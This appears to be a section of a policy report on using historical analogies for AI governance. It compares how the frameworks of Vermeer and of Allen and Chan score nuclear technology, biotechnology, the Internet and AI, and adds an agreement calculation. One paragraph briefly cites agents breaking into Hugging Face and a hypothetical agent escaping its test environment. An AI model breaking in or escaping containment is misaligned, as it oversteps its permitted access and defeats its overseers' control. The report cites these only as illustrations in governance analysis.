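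Hatz judges the nuclear analogy valuable even where the technologies differ. She argues that it provides concepts for thinking about strategy, helps people avoid policies that would fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The second benefit is the clearest, because borrowed concepts can bring assumptions with them and a proposal that is easy to discuss can still be impossible to carry out. Her selection rules also favour a positive verdict, since someone who finds the analogy useless is unlikely to study a nuclear case in detail and then base a recommendation on it. She does discuss such critics, but most are outside the 43 she selected.

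Hatz's review is still useful for checking frameworks that cover each precedent in a few pages. For example, Vermeer gives nuclear technology a single column, which combines the wartime secrecy, deterrence, inspections, reactor safety and liability law that works in Hatz's review draw on.

Specialists can also correct the history behind an analogy. Some critics of the nuclear analogy claim that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Röhrlich replies that most proliferation crises were disputes about where that line was, and that long negotiations produced the thresholds. She also rejects the story that Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, because several leading figures of the time doubted that they could stop it. Her account weakens a common objection in Hatz's sample, that AI lacks a consensus like the one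 that followed the bombing.

### The differences that specialists listed in 2026

In February 2026 more than 60 people from AI and nuclear policy met in Washington to discuss what AI governance could learn from the nuclear age. The Future of Life Institute helped to organise the workshop and paid for it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), participants emphasised several differences:

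- Governments developed nuclear weapons and still control them, while private companies lead AI development for commercial purposes.
- The catastrophic effects of nuclear weapons are certain and fairly well understood, while AI's risks are uncertain, changing and spread across civilian and military life.
- AI creates or worsens risks in other fields, for instance when armed forces use it in autonomous weapons or in decisions about a nuclear launch.
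- A wider variety of people can misuse AI, even when it has safeguards.

The summary says that AI has no international governance mechanisms. This is an overstatement, since the same document mentions the Council of Europe's convention on AI. Participants doubted that an agency modelled on the IAEA would suit AI. They preferred to start with voluntary commitments, regular talks between experts and agreements on small questions.

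Most of these differences were familiar from earlier work. A workshop background paper by Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, is more useful because it connects a difference to a particular policy. Only two isotopes are suitable for the core of a nuclear weapon, so the IAEA can define a "significant quantity" of enriched uranium or plutonium. A dangerous quantity of computing power would be much harder to define, because the danger also depends on an AI system's data, training methods and design.

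Panda also warns that AI may never have a moment like Hiroshima, and that the world may not immediately learn of a breakthrough. When the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, American aircraft detected the fallout, but analysts disagreed about what had caused it. Such uncertainty is a serious problem for the strategy that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, because a government can't sabotage a rival's project in time if it doesn't know how advanced the project is.

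### Is AI too new for analogies?

One could conclude from these differences that no analogy should guide AI policy. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, comes close to this position in *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them*, a 2023 post on the blog Windows on Theory. He considers modern AI "fundamentally new" and distrusts articles that claim AI is just like something else and is therefore either nothing new or certain to have a particular effect.

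Barak shows that even a good metaphor can mislead. He thinks human learning is a better metaphor than statistics for deep learning, the method behind modern AI. It implies that models should benefit greatly from a curriculum, as pupils do, but he had seen no convincing demonstration of this. The "stochastic parrot" metaphor is less accurate, because it gives little reason to expect that a model slightly better at predicting text would be much better at arithmetic. When OpenAI's GPT-3 language model grew from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters, it became only slightly better at predicting the next piece of text, but its accuracy at subtracting three-digit numbers rose from 9% to 94%.

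Barak does accept metaphors that compare one aspect of AI to something else, and he writes more about understanding and predicting AI than about regulating it. Many governance proposals make only this limited kind of claim. A proposal to copy aviation's accident reporting, for example, assumes that developers can learn from one another's accidents and that someone can get them to report, but not that AI works like an aircraft.

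*Against most AI risk analogies*, a 2024 forum post, is more critical of analogies. It objects that people choose them for the images they evoke. Someone who compares AI to a baby chimpanzee that may grow up to attack its owner could have chosen a golden retriever instead. The post recommends detailed arguments about AI itself. A commenter replies that nobody has a detailed model of future AI, so the alternative is just "reasoning by analogy with extra steps". The complaint about selective choice is convincing, but it supports considering both analogies more than it supports abandoning analogies.

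*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes an "analogy trap", in which governments force AI into old categories and end up with contradictory policies. But it concedes that listing AI's differences doesn't provide a workable model either. It proposes treating AI as a "societal actor" alongside states, firms and individuals, though this also looks a lot like an analogy.

The practical reply to the sceptics is that policymakers will use analogies anyway. Hatz makes this point about nuclear history, and Maas explains why this happens in law. Judges in common-law countries reason from earlier cases, and extending an old law is often easier than negotiating a new one. If analogies are unavoidable, people can at least state them openly and say where they no longer apply. For example, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses the history of tobacco and oil companies, which misrepresented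 important data, to argue for early action and transparency, but adds that AI companies may not share those companies' motives.

Using several analogies also reduces the risk of blind spots and overconfidence, which *Analysis of key AI analogies*, a forum survey, associates with relying on one. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, a further study of the beast and virus metaphors, provides some experimental support for this. People who compared the two metaphors directly could tell which crime policies each one favoured, while people who read only one rarely thought that it had influenced them. Steen and colleagues cast doubt on the size of that influence, but their experiments didn't test direct comparison. The comparison is worth repeating with officials and real AI proposals, to see whether it changes their decisions as well as what they notice.

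## Where do the frameworks disagree about the same technology, and why?

Comparing two frameworks can reveal what each one assumes. Allen and Chan's 2017 study for the Belfer Center and Vermeer's 2024 report for RAND appear to contradict each other on nuclear technology, biotechnology, computer networks and AI itself.

| | Allen and Chan | Vermeer | Main source of the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
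| Biotechnology | Strongly dual-use | Not dual-use | Different object |
| Nuclear governance | A "partial failure" on catastrophic risk | Clear successes in non-use and limited spread | Different standard of success |
| Computer networks | Serious security risks | No risks to security or safety | Different object and period |
| AI | Potentially cheap to build | Extremely high threshold of technology and expertise | Different object |

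The two studies conflict mostly because they attach similar labels to different things or judge the same history by different standards, not because they disagree about the facts. More historical research is therefore unlikely to settle most of these conflicts.

### Biotechnology with and without weapons

Different time periods may not fully explain the conflict. Vermeer's footnote limits his "No" to the time of the 1975 Asilomar conference, but elsewhere he writes, without giving a date, that recombinant DNA and the editing of human embryos are not dual-use. Scientists began editing human embryos about 40 years after Asilomar.

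Biology also had military uses in 1975. The Biological Weapons Convention had opened for signature in 1972, and Vaynman and Volpe score biological technology from 1953 onwards as having military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart.

The studies seem to disagree about biotechnology because they define it differently. Allen and Chan include biological weapons, while Vermeer excludes them, arguing that the international ban on them supports the distinction. This argument is weak because a ban changes what states may do with a technology, not what the technology can do. The treaty banning chemical weapons, for example, does not make chemistry purely civilian. Soviet delegates at Asilomar joined the consensus and spoke of an undivided scientific community while their government was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme.

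Vermeer could defend the narrow category on other grounds. He uses Asilomar to learn how researchers restrain themselves, and the researchers there worried about accidents. Leaving weapons out is reasonable for that purpose, but the entry should then be "not considered" instead of "No".

The frameworks also disagree because they define dual use differently. Allen and Chan treat it as a matter of degree, while Vermeer's table allows only yes or no. Vaynman and Volpe consider almost every technology dual-use, so on their view almost none could be marked "No."

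### How should near-accidents count?

The two verdicts on nuclear governance differ less than they seem to. Vermeer also finds that efforts to reduce the risk of nuclear war had mixed success, and "mixed success" and "partial failure" could describe the same record. The successes he calls unequivocal are on other questions, such as how many states have acquired nuclear weapons.

The remaining difference is about near-accidents, which Allen and Chan count against the system. In 1961, for example, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, neither of which detonated. Vermeer's definition of governance failure requires an adverse outcome, and an unexploded bomb hardly counts as one. But for someone trying to prevent catastrophes, the accident is alarming evidence of how much depended on a few safety devices.

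A calculation supports Allen and Chan on this point. If the chance of nuclear use had been 1% every year, the chance of 80 years without any use would have been 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%, so we can't tell from the actual record whether the system was very safe or carried a 1% annual risk. Even an annual risk of 3.7% would produce such a record about one time in 20. The real risk surely varied from year to year, but the general point holds, and near-accidents provide some of the missing evidence about how large it was.

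Near-accidents are hard to count. Governments keep many of them secret, so a country that releases its records will look more dangerous than one that doesn't. A near-accident that a safety device stopped may also show that the controls worked.

Vermeer offers a better benchmark for the spread of nuclear weapons than President Kennedy's forecast. Dozens of states could build or acquire them, but only ten have. This doesn't show how much of the restraint came from treaties and inspections, because some states relied on a nuclear-armed ally for protection. But Allen and Chan could accept these facts and keep their verdict.

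The choice of standard would also affect judgments about AI. Governance failed under either standard when agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. If an agent escaped its test environment but harmed nobody, that would count as a governance failure only under the standard that includes near-accidents.

### The Internet, encryption and cyber attacks

Allen and Chan's "cyber" category includes attacks on computers, while Vermeer's "Internet" is a set of networks and technical standards. Vermeer scores the Internet "No" for security risks and encryption, which has its own column, "Yes", so merging the two columns to match "cyber" would combine opposite scores. Vaynman and Volpe use a third category, cyber weapons, which is narrower and more dangerous than either of the others.

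The period also matters, because Vermeer argues that the Internet posed no obvious dangers at the start. The "No" in his table is stronger than the claim in his text, which is only that the Internet may pose the lowest security risks of his four technologies. The same column lists barriers to entry as "decreasing over time", which is a trend over decades, so the column has no single date.

This conflict includes a small factual question about how much people foresaw. Vermeer allows that early developers worried about privacy and information security. He cites, among other works, a 2002 retrospective on the US Air Force's security evaluation of Multics, an early computer system that many users shared. The Air Force did the evaluation in the early 1970s to learn whether such machines could protect military secrets. Multics wasn't the Internet, but some military specialists evidently saw national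 security risks in shared computing while engineers were still designing the Internet's protocols.

How governments should use the "No" depends on its date. Vermeer recommends governing AI that poses minimal risks somewhat like the Internet. The Internet fitted that description better in 1975 than it does now, because hospitals and power grids have since come to depend on it. A government that followed the precedent would therefore need to keep checking whether the AI's risks were still minimal, and decide beforehand what would lead it to change its approach.

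### Is AI expensive or cheap?

Vermeer takes his claim about the "extremely high threshold" from a 2018 paper by Maas on military AI, published only a year after the Belfer study in which Allen and Chan thought AI could be cheap. Both sources predate ChatGPT and the other large language models that made training costs widely known, so their dates are unlikely to explain the disagreement. Vermeer's report covers only generative AI. His claim may well be true of the most advanced models today, but a 2018 paper on military AI is weak evidence for it.

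The two descriptions mostly concern different activities. Building a frontier model takes a lot of money and expertise, but copying a finished model or building a weaker one can be cheap. Allen and Chan's description is also partly a forecast, because it includes the word "potentially".

Both could be right about the same model at different times. If training costs kept falling tenfold every two years, the rate that Ho and colleagues cited, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $100,000 in six years.

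This disagreement rests on a factual dispute about whether costs will keep falling at that rate. People also disagree about whether the danger begins at a fixed level of ability or comes only from the most capable systems at any given time. If it begins at a fixed level, the high cost of AI gives governments only a few years before equally dangerous AI becomes cheap. Vermeer writes separate scenarios for the two possibilities, so his remark about the high threshold does little to weaken his recommendations.

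### A small agreement check

The table below shows how often the two studies agree on nuclear technology and biotechnology, with their judgments expressed as yes-or-no answers on four shared dimensions. The yes-or-no versions of Allen and Chan's judgments and the count of agreements are this report's own.

| Shared dimension | Nuclear: Allen and Chan | Nuclear: Vermeer | Biotechnology: Allen and Chan | Biotechnology: Vermeer |
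|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious risk of harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dual use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to entry | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Physical activity that someone can monitor or control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Agreements* | | *4 of 4* | | *2 of 4* |

The studies agree on six of the eight comparisons, or 75%. Several of the entries required a judgment call:

- The table turns every degree of dual use into "Yes", which hides any difference between nuclear technology and biotechnology.
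- Biotechnology is cheap compared with a nuclear programme, which justifies the "No" for barriers. But the Soviet biological weapons programme was huge, so another reader might enter "Yes".
- Allen and Chan ask how hard it is to monitor a technology, while Vermeer asks whether it has physical assets that someone can control. A government can license a clinic that edits embryos even if foreign intelligence services can't tell what happens inside a laboratory. The conflict on the last row may therefore come from treating two questions as one.
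- Vermeer's "genetic engineering" covers much less than biotechnology, as the dispute over dual use shows.

The 75% is also less impressive than it sounds, because two studies that answer "Yes" most of the time will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. Each study has six "Yes" answers out of eight. If each gave its answers at random in that proportion, they would agree 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

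(0.75 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Changing Vermeer's disputed entry on dual use to "Yes" would raise kappa to 0.6. Changing only Allen and Chan's entry on the barriers to biotechnology to "Yes" would lower it to −0.2, slightly worse than chance. Eight answers are far too few for a reliable figure, and all the disagreement is about biotechnology. Nuclear technology is such an extreme case that most scoring systems would probably agree on it.

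### How independent coders could test the scores

A proper test would ask whether other people, given the same instructions and evidence, reach the same scores. It could work like this:

1. The researchers write rules that fix the object, the period and the threshold for each entry. "High barriers", for instance, might mean that fewer than ten organisations could build the technology in a given year.
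2. Two or more coders read the same historical material and score it separately, without seeing the original scores or the verdict.
3. The researchers calculate the agreement on each dimension, correct it for chance, and publish the disagreements.
4. They work out the verdict again from each coder's scores. A disagreement that leaves the verdict unchanged matters less than one that reverses it.

Vermeer gives nuclear technology a "Yes" for high barriers, even though dozens of states could build or acquire the weapons, and gives encryption a "No". He doesn't say where the threshold between them lies, and readers would need to know that to score a new technology consistently.

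Neither Vermeer nor Allen and Chan published rules for turning a history into a score, or figures on how reliable their scores are. Readers can use Vermeer's histories to question an entry, but the histories don't show whether those readers would have given it the same score.

Vaynman and Volpe come closest to a scoring method that others could test, because they provide rules for inclusion and an appendix. Each of their 29 episodes has three scores (one for distinguishability and two for integration), so a second team would have 87 judgments to check. However, they knew which episodes had led to an agreement when they scored them. Independent coders might find it hard to forget that states limited missiles, but they could work from descriptions of the hardware that leave out the negotiations.

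Hatz's selection rules let readers check whether she overlooked a work, but they have nothing to do with scoring technologies.

Perfect agreement between coders wouldn't make a score correct. For example, if the rules exclude weapons, two careful coders will agree that genetic engineering is not dual-use, but Allen and Chan would still disagree.

### What the choice of cases leaves out

Allen and Chan looked for technologies that had transformed national security because they expected AI to do the same. This is a sensible way to study AI as a military technology, but it assumes part of the answer, since studying such technologies will produce lessons about military power.

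Vermeer defends his choice of cases on the grounds that influential people already invoke them. He doesn't claim to offer exhaustive histories or a perfect analogue, and his report is the first in a RAND series called *What Is AI Like?*, so he didn't need to cover everything.

Removing one case at a time shows how much his verdicts depend on which cases he chose. Without genetic engineering, his advice for AI that is dangerous but cheap would have no positive model, only the warning from encryption. Without nuclear technology, no case would closely match AI that is dangerous, expensive and controllable, because the other three cases each share only two of its four entries.

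Adding cases can change the result too. In a 2026 episode of RAND's podcast *Expert Insights*, researcher Michael Mazarr looks for parallels to AI in the Industrial Revolution, including electricity and railroads. He treats these as general-purpose technologies, which affect many parts of an economy at once. Both frameworks leave these technologies out, and Vermeer considers only technologies that developed after the Second World War.

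By this reference's scoring, railways would get a "Yes" on all four rows of Vermeer's table, the same as nuclear technology and AI in his first scenario. They caused fatal accidents, carried troops as well as passengers, cost a great deal to build and ran on tracks that nobody could hide. Yet governments regulated them mainly through national safety inspectors and rules on prices, with no equivalent of the IAEA. Railways and nuclear technology score the same because a "Yes" for risk covers both a train crash and a nuclear war. Vermeer noticed a similar problem with automated vehicles and suggested that future work should examine them.

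Chemistry is also missing from the comparison. Chemical weapons are dangerous, dual-use and much cheaper than nuclear ones, so chemistry would match AI on the first three of the four rows in the cheap and dangerous scenario, while genetic engineering matches on only two. Chemistry also has a treaty with real inspections, so it looks like a better model than Asilomar, but inspectors need something physical to inspect, and chemistry differs from AI on the fourth row, controllable physical assets. Adding chemistry would therefore strengthen the case for inspections only if cheap AI still depended on hardware that someone could track.

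Product safety law may be the most important omission, because governments already use it for AI. Hatz observes that nuclear models appear to dominate proposals about global catastrophic risk and international security, whereas the EU's AI Act and the OECD's AI Principles draw on other frameworks, including product safety law and responsible innovation. Researchers who select the precedents that influential people mention will therefore get different cases depending on whom they read.

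Product safety rules would add an option between strict controls and self-restraint in Vermeer's third scenario. Many dangerous products are cheap to make, and governments can still require sellers to test them, warn buyers and recall faulty ones. These rules work because a seller has a business to lose. They would do little to stop a developer who uploads a dangerous model anonymously and for free, so they could supplement Vermeer's advice for that scenario but not replace it.

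Both studies also judge success largely from an American point of view. Preserving American technological leadership is one of Allen and Chan's three goals. Vermeer counts the market share that American firms lost among the harms of encryption controls, though the loss presumably benefited the foreign firms that gained it. He also treats the Internet engineers' refusal to help officials access communications as one of the trade-offs of private governance, while a government worried about American surveillance would see it as a benefit.

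Nuclear nonproliferation also looks different from outside the United States. A state that gave up the option of building nuclear weapons may value their limited spread as much as Washington does, but resent that the existing nuclear powers kept theirs. It could accept all of Vermeer's facts about who has the bomb and still hesitate to call the system an unequivocal success. If it also has no leading AI company, it would have similar reservations about an AI treaty that let the leaders keep their most powerful models and asked everyone else not to build comparable ones.
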